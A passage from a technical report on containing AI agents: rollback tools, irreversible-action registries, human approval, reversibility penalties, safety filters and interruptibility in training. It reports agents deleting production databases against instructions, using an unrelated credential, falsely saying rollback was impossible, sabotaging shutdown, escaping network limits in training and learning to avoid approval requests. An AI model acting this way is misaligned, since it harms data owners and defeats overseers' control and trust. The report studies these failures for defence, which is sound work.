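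*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reports that STRATUS repaired faults at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two benchmarks. That figure doesn't isolate the undo agent's contribution. STRATUS may keep a harmful change if the severity measure misses a side effect of a repair.

*Cordon* delays all of a task's effects until the task ends. The agent edits a shadow copy of the files, while emails and other outside actions wait in an outbox. Software then checks the file changes and queued actions together, including which data each one came from, and either applies them all or discards them all.

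The researchers tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful result, such as a mass deletion or a leaked secret. Without protection, the agent caused the harm in all 45. Simplified versions of existing defences stopped 14 in time, detected five too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45, and undoing a failed step took a median of about four milliseconds.

The researchers designed the workflows themselves, around the weaknesses that Cordon addresses, and tested rollback on only five failed runs. Cordon also can't take back a message once the outbox has sent it. An agent that needs a reply to an email before it can continue would have to split its task into two transactions, and the first email would go out before Cordon could check the rest of the task.

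Before the agent acts, POLAR searches for a way to undo the action. It builds a sequence of undo steps from a hand-written list of which tools reverse which others. Each step gets a score from 0 to 1, with deductions for losses such as a cancellation fee, and the sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. If three steps score 1, 0.99 and 0.7, the sequence scores 0.7. The minimum score in the tests was 0.8, so POLAR would block the action.

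Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and setting. Qwen3-8B's airline score rose from 0.35 to 0.46, but GPT-OSS-120B's shop score fell from 0.46 to 0.21. POLAR blocked that model's attempts to process returns 150 times, although customers often have good reason to ask for a return.

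A version of POLAR without any usable undo steps refused nearly every change and raised Qwen3-8B's airline score by 0.087. The full version raised it by 0.080 in the same set of tests, so the search showed no advantage over refusing almost everything. Reversibility seems better suited to deciding which actions need a check than which to forbid.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent act without asking if the software can undo the action or has limited its reach in advance. Other actions go to a second model, which has no tools and may suggest a safer way to do the same work. If the two models don't find a safer way, a person decides.

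### Repeating an action after a restore

Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint does not undo the actions it has taken since. Suppose the refund agent saves a checkpoint, pays a customer $20 and then crashes. When staff restore the checkpoint, the agent has no record of the payment and may pay the customer again.

Ordinary software avoids this by attaching a key to each request so that the payment service can recognise a repeat. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can fail with a language model. The model writes the request again from scratch, perhaps with different wording or a different amount. If the software derives the key from the request, a change like this produces a different key.

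*ACRFence* (2026) keeps a log of irreversible actions outside the agent. After a restore, a language model compares each new request with the log. If the request means the same as an earlier one, the software returns the recorded response instead of repeating the action. If the recipient or amount has changed, the software blocks the request until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. It also warns the agent about credentials it has already used up, since a restore can otherwise bring back a one-time permission.

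According to *Resume Means Resume* (2026), the evidence for ACRFence is a proof of concept and a survey of reported software issues. ACRFence's comparison also relies on a model's judgement. For refunds, the shop can more simply have its payment software refuse to return more than the customer paid for an order, however the agent words the request.

A restored agent may also repeat its original mistake. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in 35, but in 56 the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. A language model made these judgements, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

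### Losing later work in a restore

A perfect restore can itself do harm. Suppose the agent changes some prices at 9:00 and customers place 30 orders before staff notice at 11:00. Restoring the 8:59 copy of the database would correct the prices but erase the 30 orders.

Waghmare and Sufi demonstrated the problem with four small test files. An agent edited each file, and then a person edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the person's work in all four. A simple guard, which blocked the restore if the file had changed since the agent's edit, saved that work but left the agent's mistake in place.

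A three-way merge did better. It compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, and removes only the agent's changes. This worked in all four files when the edits were in different paragraphs. When both edits affected the same line, the merge program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

The same thing happened with a database. An agent created a table, and another user added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state, but also deleted the user's row. A test that checks only whether the original state was restored would count this as a success.

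Git also undid the wrong change. After a colleague had committed later work, the experimenters used a common command to go back one step, which removed the colleague's change from the branch history and kept the agent's. The edits in these experiments happened one after another, so the results don't cover a colleague who is typing while the restore runs.

### Sorting 536 real tools

The five classes are useful only if someone assigns tools to them correctly. Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software. AI systems helped draft and check it. The registry lists 115 tools as irreversible, which is 21% of all the tools but 57% of those that change anything.

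Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, which included every tool in R1 and R2.

| Registry class | Tools in registry | Tools reviewed | Same class after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 18 | 18 | 5 |
| R3 | 39 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 115 | 34 | 30 |

Sufi gave 148 ratings and left two tools unrated for lack of evidence. Of the ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. The worst result was for R1, the class in which an agent may change something without asking, where he moved 30 of the 31 tools to a higher class.

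This doesn't mean the registry is wrong half the time. Sufi is a coauthor, not an independent reviewer, and he approved 139 of the ratings in batches that an AI system proposed. Some disagreements arose because the definitions leave room for interpretation, for example on whether an automatic notification counts as an outsider seeing the change.

The right class for an action can also depend on the circumstances. When the researchers closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, reopening the tab restored the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. When the text was in a rich-text editor, none of the three browsers restored it. A company therefore has to test recovery with its own software before it treats an action as restorable.

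Waghmare and Sufi also applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet agents from AgentDojo and a customer-service benchmark. They compared a plain read/write rule, which requires approval whenever a tool changes something, with a "session guard". Once an agent has read any data, the guard treats every tool that could send data outside as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list.

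An attack reached its goal in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of them. The session guard would have required approval for that action in all 29, compared with 18 for the read/write rule. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard would have produced only nine more approval requests than the read/write rule (1,904 against 1,895).

All 11 extra cases depended on the decision to treat reading a web page as a way to leak data, since the address an agent requests can contain a secret. When the researchers treated web pages as ordinary reading, the guard caught 18 attacks, the same number as the simpler rule.

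The study replayed old records, so no person approved or refused anything, and no agent could react to a refusal. The results come from only one model. The guard would have interrupted 651 of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had succeeded, so a company that adopted it would need people to answer many approval requests.

### Asking a person

Human approval is the usual safeguard for irreversible actions, but it works only if the person checks the request. At the session guard's rate, an agent doing 100 tasks a day would produce about 157 requests, or one every three minutes of an eight-hour day.

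Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests. Most requests are probably reasonable, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. A separate Anthropic study found that new users let the agent run with automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and long-standing users in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them may have changed how they supervise it rather than stopped supervising.

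Medicine has a longer record of this problem. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies of software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions. Doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings. Many of these overrides were correct, because the software also warned about harmless combinations.

The shop can make approval more reliable by asking staff for it less often. In the same study of agent use, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its API looked irreversible. If the shop's agent is similar, staff could focus on those few actions and let the software handle the reversible ones. But Anthropic used a model to classify the actions, and the difficulties with the 536 tools are a reason for caution about such estimates.

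The form of the approval request also matters. L3M shows the person what an action will do instead of a line of code. Cordon ties each approval to a single request, as SecureClaw does, and also sets a time limit. The shop could require staff to type the name of the database they are about to delete, which is hard to do without reading the request.

### Deleted production data

Several companies have learned by accident what an agent can delete and what they can recover. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no further changes. It then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data. In response, Replit separated the databases its agent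 uses for development from the live ones.

In early 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course provider DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code to move a website. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure from a written description. Grigorev had changed computers, and Terraform's record of what already existed was missing at first. During the clean-up, the agent ran a command that destroyed the live course platform, including two and a half years of student work. The automatic snapshots disappeared with the database. Amazon, which hosted the platform, found another snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see and restored the data about a day later.

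In April 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Jer Crane, the founder, said the agent had been working on a test system when it ran into a problem with a credential. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used the key to delete a storage volume at the hosting company, Railway. The volume also held the backups, and Crane's newest other copy was three months old. Railway later recovered the data and changed the command so that deletions take effect only after a delay.

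All three owners got their data back because the hosting company had a copy or a rollback feature that the agent hadn't destroyed. None of them had planned for this, and two had lost their backups along with the original. These are only the cases that became public, so they don't show how often recovery succeeds.

A backup is much safer when the agent's credentials can't delete it. The shop can keep copies in a separate account, and set the database to mark records as deleted for 30 days before erasing them. Neither measure helps if the copy is incomplete or nobody knows how to restore it, so staff need to practise restoring it. Keeping deleted records can also create a legal problem, because a customer who asks the shop to erase personal data may have a right to have it removed from the copies too.

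### Reversibility in the objective

Backups, staging and approval all work from outside the agent. Reinforcement learning researchers have also tried to make the agent itself prefer actions it can reverse, by changing its learning signal.

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies together, one to do the task and one to return the robot to its starting state. The reset policy also learns to estimate how likely it is to succeed. Before each action, software checks this estimate and hands control to the reset policy if the estimate is too low. In simulated tasks, such as running near a cliff, the method greatly reduced the number of times a person had to reset the robot.

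The estimate has to come from experience, so the robot may need to get stuck several times before it learns which situations to avoid. That is acceptable in a simulator but not where a single mistake could be disastrous. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) reduced the need for such experience by training a network to predict which of two observations came first. If its predictions are always correct, as they could be for an egg before and after it breaks, the change is probably irreversible.

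Relative reachability, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues introduced in 2018, puts a price on lost options. It compares the current state s with a baseline b, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The penalty is

d(s, b) = (1/N) × Σ max( R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0 ),

where the sum runs over all N possible states x, and R(s, x) is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. As with the KL penalty, training maximises the task reward minus β × d.

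Suppose a warehouse robot and a box can be in 20 arrangements, all of which the robot can reach at first. If the robot pushes the box into a corner, it can't get it out again, and it can reach only 12 arrangements. Ignoring the time it takes to reach them, the penalty is 8/20 = 0.4. If pushing the box gives the robot 0.1 more reward than taking a detour, then with β = 1 the robot will take the detour. With β = 0.2, the weighted penalty is only 0.08, so the robot will push the box.

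The researchers' experiments in small grid worlds showed that the choice of baseline affects how the agent behaves. In one, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt, where it broke as it would have in the baseline. In another, the baseline was the starting state, and the agent took food off a belt to stop a person from eating it, because eating it was irreversible. The researchers avoided both problems by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that step.

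Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), uses goals instead of states to measure side effects. It gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises any action that changes how well the agent could achieve them, compared with doing nothing. The penalty applies to gains as well as losses, so it also discourages the agent from gathering power it doesn't need. Randomly chosen goals were enough to prevent most side effects in small grid worlds. In 2020 Turner and other colleagues applied the method to SafeLife, a larger game in which careless moves destroy living patterns. With a single random extra goal, the agent did its task about as well as an agent without the penalty and caused fewer side effects.

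Both penalties have loopholes. Comparing an action with doing nothing at the current step can miss delayed harm. Once the agent has started a slow leak, a flood will follow even if the agent then does nothing, so the flood adds no penalty when it happens. Designers can simulate the later effects of each action, but this requires an accurate model of the world. The penalties also don't count harm that doesn't reduce the agent's own options. If the shop's agent reveals a customer's address, it can still do everything it could do before.

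Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, pointed out another loophole, in which an agent builds a helper and then restricts itself so that its own abilities stay close to the baseline. The helper could then cause large effects while the penalty, which measures only what the first agent can do, stays small.

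## Training a system inside the limits

Changing an agent's objective doesn't guarantee that it will avoid harm, so developers often also keep a safety filter between the agent and the outside world. The filter is especially useful during training, when the agent tries many bad actions because it hasn't yet learned which ones are good. But the agent also learns from each action it tries, so when the filter replaces a requested action with another, the developer has to decide which of the two the agent should learn from.

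### Replacement, projection and masking

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys 47 works in which a filter guarantees safety both during and after training, and sorts the filters by how they handle a forbidden action.

Take the robot that may approach a person at no more than 0.2 m/s when it is 0.7 m away. Suppose its policy can choose between four speeds, and at this distance it picks 1 m/s 60% of the time. With replacement, the filter discards the forbidden speed and substitutes an allowed one, either at random or by a fixed rule such as "stop". With projection, it substitutes the closest allowed speed. With masking, the software removes the forbidden speed before the policy chooses, and divides each remaining probability by the sum of those that remain:

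π′(a) = π(a) / Σ π(b), where the sum runs over the allowed actions b.

The table shows how often the robot would then move at each speed.

| Speed | Policy alone | Replacement, random | Replacement, stop | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 10% | 30% | 70% | 10% | 25% |
| 0.1 m/s | 10% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| 0.2 m/s | 20% | 40% | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| 1 m/s | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

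All four filters keep the robot within the limit, but they give it different experience to learn from. With projection, it spends most of its time exactly at the limit. Krasowski and colleagues found that this often left few safe actions for the next step, and that small numerical errors sometimes made the search for the closest safe action fail. Random replacement makes the experience more varied, but the replacement actions are unrelated to the ones the policy chose.

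The methods also require different information. Replacement, such as saving a forbidden email as a draft, requires only one action known to be safe. Masking, such as hiding the email tool from an agent that doesn't need it, requires checking every option. Projection requires a measure of distance between actions, which is easy to define for speeds but not for tool calls, since there is no obvious way to decide which allowed email is closest to a forbidden one.

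As with control barrier functions, the guarantee holds only if the robot starts in a safe state and always has a permitted action. Proving this requires a model of the robot and its surroundings that covers the worst disturbance they can produce. Nobody has such a model of the internet, so a filter on a software agent's tool calls can be useful but cannot yet be proven safe in this sense.

### What to record

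Suppose the robot's policy requests 1 m/s, the filter allows 0.2 m/s, and the robot earns a reward of 0.5 for the progress it makes. The developer can record this event in four ways:

- The intended action, so that the policy learns that requesting 1 m/s earned 0.5.
- The executed action, so that it learns that moving at 0.2 m/s earned 0.5.
- The intended action with a penalty of, say, 0.3, so that it learns that requesting 1 m/s earned only 0.2.
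- Both the executed action and the penalised request, as two separate lessons.

Recording the intended action leaves the training method unchanged and treats the filter as part of the environment. Training then does little to change a policy that outputs 1 m/s, because that output works well enough while the filter is there. If somebody later removes the filter, the robot may move at 1 m/s.

Recording the executed action keeps the record accurate, but it can cause problems for on-policy training methods, which learn from actions the current policy chose, because here the filter chose the action. Off-policy methods can learn from actions that came from other sources, such as another policy or a filter.

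### Results on a pendulum and a drone

Krasowski and colleagues compared these choices on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and holding a drone steady against random disturbances. The drone could move only in a vertical plane. The training algorithms were TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO, one with continuous actions and one that chose actions from a fixed list. They trained every combination ten times with different random seeds.

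No filtered system broke a safety limit in either task. On the pendulum, nearly all of them also got about the same score, so the drone task is more informative. In the drone task, replacement scored best on average over the five algorithms. The table gives the scores of three of the algorithms in test flights after training, with the intended action recorded, no penalty, and random replacement. Scores closer to zero are better.

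| Algorithm | No filter | Replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, fixed list | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

Some algorithms differed from the average. Masking was best for TD3, and projection beat random replacement for continuous PPO. The filters kept two of these algorithms safe and also helped them do the task. One likely reason is that a filter leaves fewer actions to explore and rules out many of the worst ones. Without a filter, continuous PPO and TD3 had safety-violation rates of 0.94 and 0.95 even after training. PPO with a fixed list of actions learned to fly safely without a filter, and adding one only lowered its score.

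The developers' choice of which actions to record mattered at least as much as the type of filter. When PPO with a fixed list learned from executed actions under replacement, its score fell from −0.13 to −0.42, and the filter intervened in 82% of steps instead of 2%. This fits the explanation above, since PPO is an on-policy method.

A fixed penalty for each intervention improved training on average. With projection, it raised the score of PPO with a fixed list from −0.34 to −0.24 and cut interventions from 46% of steps to 2%. With replacement, it raised continuous PPO's score from −0.39 to −0.28, but made no difference to SAC's and slightly lowered TD3's, from −0.19 to −0.21. PPO's scores varied widely from flight to flight, so small differences between them mean little.

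These results are evidence against a strict version of consequence bounding, in which limits never affect the learning signal. A system that learns nothing from being blocked may keep requesting forbidden actions and relying on the filter to stop each one. The penalty is still narrower than a penalty on reasoning or on departure from an earlier model. It applies only when the system attempts a forbidden action, so the robot can consider moving at 1 m/s without losing reward.

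### The size of the penalty

Choosing the penalty is harder than it looks from the benchmark. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) trained a simulated robot to reach the right button among moving obstacles, with an emergency stop that took over whenever a collision was possible. A penalty of 0.01 per stop did not change how often the stop took over. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot learned to put avoiding the stop ahead of the task, and its performance on the task collapsed.

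The robot avoided situations in which the emergency stop might act, including most of the useful ones, though it didn't tamper with the stop itself. Similarly, if a shop heavily penalised its refund agent for every blocked payment, the agent might stop offering refunds near the cap, even to customers who were owed them.

Thumm and colleagues found a way to reduce interventions without a penalty. Before each movement, software checks whether any part of it could trigger an emergency stop. If so, the software substitutes either a random movement that passes the check or a movement to a nearby point the robot can reach safely. In a simulation of a robot arm working near a person, this cut emergency stops from 2.5% of steps to about 0.25%, with little or no loss of performance. Random substitution worked less well in the obstacle tasks because the software often failed to find a movement that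 passed.

Another method automatically adjusts the penalty for each intervention to keep the total below a target. It reduced wrong button presses, which the emergency stop didn't cover, but it failed to learn a good policy for the robot arm even after extensive tuning.

A penalty can also help for a mathematical reason. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, analysed what they call action aliasing, in which projection maps many unsafe actions to the same safe one. Suppose the best speed for the robot is 0.1 m/s, and its policy currently requests 1 m/s. Requests for 0.9, 1 and 2 m/s all produce a movement at 0.2 m/s and earn the same reward. Training looks for small changes to the request that would increase the reward, but here no small change affects it, so the policy can get stuck at 1 m/s.

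A penalty that grows with the size of the correction restores the missing information. The usual form is

penalty = w × (requested speed − executed speed)²,

where the developer chooses the weight w. With w = 1, the penalty is 0.64 for a request of 1 m/s and 0.49 for 0.9 m/s, so training moves the request downwards. Once the request is within the limit, the penalty is zero and the ordinary reward can guide it to 0.1 m/s. A fixed penalty would be the same for 0.9 and 1 m/s and would give no direction between them.

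Markgraf and colleagues compared two places to put the filter. If developers treat it as part of the environment, the system has to learn the filter's effects from experience. If they build it into the policy, training can calculate how the filter's output responds to a change in the request. For a request of 1 m/s, the calculated response is exactly zero, which gives training no slope to follow. An estimate learned from experience always has errors, and these may happen to leave some slope.

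They tested both designs on four tasks: the pendulum, the drone, navigation around obstacles, and managing a building's energy use. They proved that the two designs are equivalent for A2C, an on-policy algorithm. With TD3, putting the filter in the environment worked clearly better on three tasks, and some runs with the filter in the policy never learned the task. Adding a suitable penalty term fixed those failures. With the better of two penalty terms, the filter in the policy always matched or beat the filter in the environment with a penalty. Putting the filter in the policy also took three to 12 times as much computing time.

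The penalty didn't always help. On the navigation task, where the shortest route passes close to obstacles, it slightly reduced A2C's performance. On the pendulum, large penalty weights could reduce performance substantially when the filter was part of the environment. The main comparisons use the best of four weights for each method, which makes the penalties look easier to set than they would be for a developer who can't try all four.

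Penalties work best when doing the task well also keeps the system away from its limits, as when a drone's task is to hover in the middle of its safe region. When the best action is next to a limit, the penalty discourages good actions as well as bad ones.

### Learning from interruptions

Filters apply fixed rules, but people also interrupt systems for reasons the system can't predict. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that installing a kill switch is technically easy. The difficulty is training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid the switch.

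*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) defines an agent as safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't stop it from learning the policy that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. In the paper's example, a robot gets more reward for fetching boxes from outside a warehouse than for sorting boxes inside. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it back in. A robot that learns from those interruptions may come to prefer staying inside, even in good weather.

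Whether this happens depends on a detail of the training algorithm. Many algorithms estimate the value Q of taking an action in a given state, and they move the old estimate towards a target after each step. Q-learning, an off-policy method, uses the best action available in the next state:

target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the discount γ makes later rewards count for less. Sarsa, an on-policy method, uses the action a′ that the agent really takes next:

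target = r + γ × Q(s′, a′).

Suppose the agent's own next choice would be worth 10, but a person forces it to take an action worth 2. With no immediate reward and a discount of 0.9, Q-learning's target is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and Sarsa's is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If people interrupt this way half the time, Sarsa's estimate settles around 5.4, halfway between the two targets. A Sarsa agent will then switch to another route worth 6 on which nobody interrupts. Q-learning still values the original route at 9, so a Q-learning agent has no reason to switch.

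Sarsa needs only a small change to pass. The developer can calculate the target from the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption, instead of the action it took.

The agent must also sometimes finish its task without interruption. If people always stopped the robot at the warehouse door, it could never learn the value of fetching boxes. Under the theory, interruptions can therefore become more frequent over time, but only slowly. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that it is sufficient for an attempted interruption to take effect with probability 1 − c/log(t) at step t. With c = 1 and natural logarithms, that is about 86% at step 1,000 and 93% at step 1,000,000. Real operators would interrupt less often than in the theory's worst case, so they could probably raise this probability faster.

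When several agents learn together, one can also learn to keep a human from interrupting another. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes control and brakes, which slows both cars down. He doesn't brake when the car behind is too close, because he fears a collision. The car behind can therefore learn to follow dangerously closely, so that Adam won't brake and both cars stay fast.

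Their solution depends on what the agents can observe. If every agent sees what all the others do, an update such as Q-learning's is enough. If each sees only its own actions, the developer has to mark the interruptions and remove the affected steps from the training data. The proofs assume a finite number of situations and a table with an entry for each action in each situation, but large neural networks work very differently.

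Safe interruptibility seems to contradict the evidence in favour of penalties, because a penalty teaches the system to avoid interventions, whereas a safely interruptible system learns nothing from them. The better choice depends on why the intervention happened and how the system could avoid it. A robot that moves too fast near a person has made a mistake it should learn from, but a robot switched off because of rain or a fire drill has done nothing wrong. A penalty is fairly safe when the system can avoid the intervention only by behaving better, but risky when it could also hide what it is doing, disable the filter or put pressure on the operator, as the car behind Adam does.

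### Interrupting language models

Developers usually train language-model agents with policy-gradient methods, which make actions more likely when they lead to high total reward. These methods are not safely interruptible by default, because the total includes any reward received after an interruption.

In one common training method, the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's score is compared with the group's average. Suppose a coding agent makes four attempts to repair a database. In two, it asks staff to approve a change, but they are busy and stop the run, so it scores 0. In the other two, it finds a way that needs no approval and scores 1. The average is 0.5, so training makes the actions in the stopped attempts less likely, including the request for approval. The agent learns to avoid asking, even though nobody set a penalty for it.

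The developer could leave interrupted attempts out of the comparison, much as El Mhamdi and colleagues remove affected steps. The two remaining attempts would each score 1, which equals their average, so the agent would learn nothing about asking for approval. However, if staff stopped the run because the change was dangerous, leaving it out would discard a useful lesson, so somebody has to label the reason for each interruption. Alternatively, the developer could finish the interrupted attempt in a simulation and use the resulting score.

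A small experiment illustrates the concern about on-policy methods. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues placed agents in a simple maze where an interruption sometimes stopped them and pressing a button disabled the interruption. An agent trained with A2C learned to press the button, while one trained with a variant of Q-learning did not. The researchers attributed this difference to a detail of their A2C implementation, so the result does not confirm the theory.

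Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish also reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) that several leading models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, in up to 97% of runs under some conditions. The experiment didn't isolate the effect of training, and the models may instead have given the task more weight than the shutdown. But it shows that developers can't assume a language model will ignore the possibility of being interrupted.

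When a filter blocks a language model's tool call, the developer can have the filter return a message explaining why, instead of penalizing the model. The model can then try something else in the same attempt, and if it succeeds in an allowed way, the reward reinforces the correction. The validation messages in the bounded-autonomy study may have helped its agent in a similar way, although that agent was not learning from them between tasks.

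### Errors that nobody can repair

Most learning theory assumes that a system can recover from any mistake and can therefore safely try everything at least once. That assumption fails for an agent that might delete the only copy of a database. As Shu and Wei's calculation showed, even a very unlikely error of this kind becomes likely if the agent acts often enough.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), Plaut, Zhu and Russell studied a learner that can ask a mentor what to do. They proved that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking at a constant rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, the rate of questions can fall towards zero while the learner stays nearly as safe as the mentor.

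*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) covers the case where no mentor is available. In each round, the agent sees an input and either commits, by running an existing policy, or abstains, which always earns zero. Committing can earn only a limited reward but can lose any amount. The agent also knows that the expected reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs, so similar inputs have similar expected rewards.

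One bad result can therefore rule out a whole region. If committing on one input has an expected reward of −5 and L is 2, the expected reward at distance d can't exceed −5 + 2d. It must be negative for every input closer than 2.5, so the agent should abstain on all of them without trying them. The algorithm also abstains on all inputs outside a trusted region. Liaw and Plaut proved that if the inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, the agent's average shortfall compared with the best possible rule approaches zero over time.

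The result shows that a cautious learner can become useful, but the assumptions behind it are hard for a software agent to meet. Similar inputs may not have similar outcomes, since two commands that differ by one word can have completely different effects. Abstaining also has to be safe, which it may not be for a system that is halfway through moving a database. And a long-run average is a poor guide to the first large loss, which may be enough to put the operator out of business.

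In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried to prevent such errors in practice. For about four hours, a person watched an agent learn to play Atari games and blocked any action that would lead to a "catastrophe", a mistake the researchers had defined in advance. The software replaced each blocked action and gave the agent a penalty. A separate network learned to imitate the person's decisions and then took over the blocking for the rest of training.

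This worked in Pong and Space Invaders, where the catastrophes were easy to recognise. In Space Invaders, for example, it counted as a catastrophe if the agent shot its own defensive barriers. The network blocked every catastrophe without slowing the agent's learning. Agents that were only penalised, with no blocking, still caused occasional catastrophes. The researchers attributed this to forgetting, because an agent that has avoided a mistake for a long time is no longer reminded that the mistake is bad. This is a strong reason to keep the network in place even after a penalty seems to have worked.

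The method was less successful in Road Runner, where an agent could gain points by deliberately losing a life and replaying the first level. Blocking made this less frequent but didn't end it, because the agent found situations that the blocking network misjudged. A policy can learn to exploit the errors of a learned filter that supervises it, just as it can exploit those of a learned reward model. A speed limit written in conventional software doesn't have this weakness, but nobody can write such a rule for every kind of harm.

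Rarer mistakes would also require much more human work. If a network needs 1,000 examples of a mistake that happens once in 10,000 actions, and a person checks one action per second, collecting the examples takes 10 million seconds, or about 2,800 hours, which is well over a year of full-time work. The researchers concluded that the scheme would not scale to harder environments without major changes.

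### The training pauses of 2026

Developers can stop a training run when they can't trust the limits around it. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so after their agents reached real systems outside their test environments.

In August, OpenAI paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused only its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, for several weeks, and halted external cyber evaluations, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August.

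OpenAI's next pause was broader. After an agent got past its network limits during a training run on 20 September, the company stopped the run and then said it would pause other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The Associated Press connected the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

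It makes sense to set the limit at tool use, because an agent in training affects the outside world through its tools. A model that only writes answers to mathematics problems can explore freely with little direct risk. But developers can't teach a model to use tools well without letting it use them, so a long pause also delays safer tool use.

The September run also shows the limits of a penalty. The agent contacted an outside chatbot even though its reward penalised doing so, and only the network controls could have prevented it. A developer who restarts such a run must decide how to handle recorded attempts in which the agent escaped. If escaping helped the agent finish its task, an uncorrected score would reinforce the escape. Discarding those attempts avoids this but teaches the agent nothing about escaping. Penalising them may teach it to stay inside, or only to avoid the kinds of escape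 that monitoring detects.

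## Testing whether the limits hold

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after the September escape. Before restarting, it needed evidence that the repaired limits would hold. A shop needs similar evidence before it connects an agent to its payment account. The evidence it should look for depends on whether ordinary code or a model's judgement enforces the limit.

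The $20 refund cap is a comparison in ordinary code. An engineer can read it, and a test program can submit every amount from zero to $1,000 in one-cent steps, a total of 100,001 requests. The test should also include negative amounts, missing amounts and other currencies, because programmers often forget them. The code returns the same result for the same request every time, so the shop needs to repeat the test only when somebody changes the software.

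A filter that asks a language model whether an email reveals private data may catch a leak in one run and miss the same leak in the next. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) notes that whole agents also vary, since they can take different paths from the same starting state. Testers therefore have to run many trials and estimate how often the limit fails. Some designs, such as Progent, need both repeated trials and ordinary software tests, because a model writes the rules and software blocks every call outside them.

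A limit can fail even when its separate parts pass their tests. The forum post *Six results from building agent containment* describes a ledger meant to add up an agent's risk over many sessions, so that the agent couldn't stay below a threshold by spreading out its actions. The ledger passed all 24 unit tests, which check small pieces of a program. When its builder tried to break it, he found it could never have triggered. A useful test follows a request all the way from the agent to the effect.

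### What no checker can do

Testing is needed because no checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it would do harm before it runs. This follows from computability theory, the study of which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve.

If a checker could always tell whether a program would do harm, it could also tell whether any given harmless calculation finishes. We could write a program that runs the calculation and then deletes the customer database, and that program would do harm only if the calculation finished. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether any given calculation finishes, so such a checker cannot exist. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this kind of argument to the containment of superintelligent AI in 2021.

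In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from Rice's theorem (1953), which concerns properties of what a program does, not how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Having only effects that comply with the shop's policy is a property of this kind, unless the policy allows everything or forbids everything.

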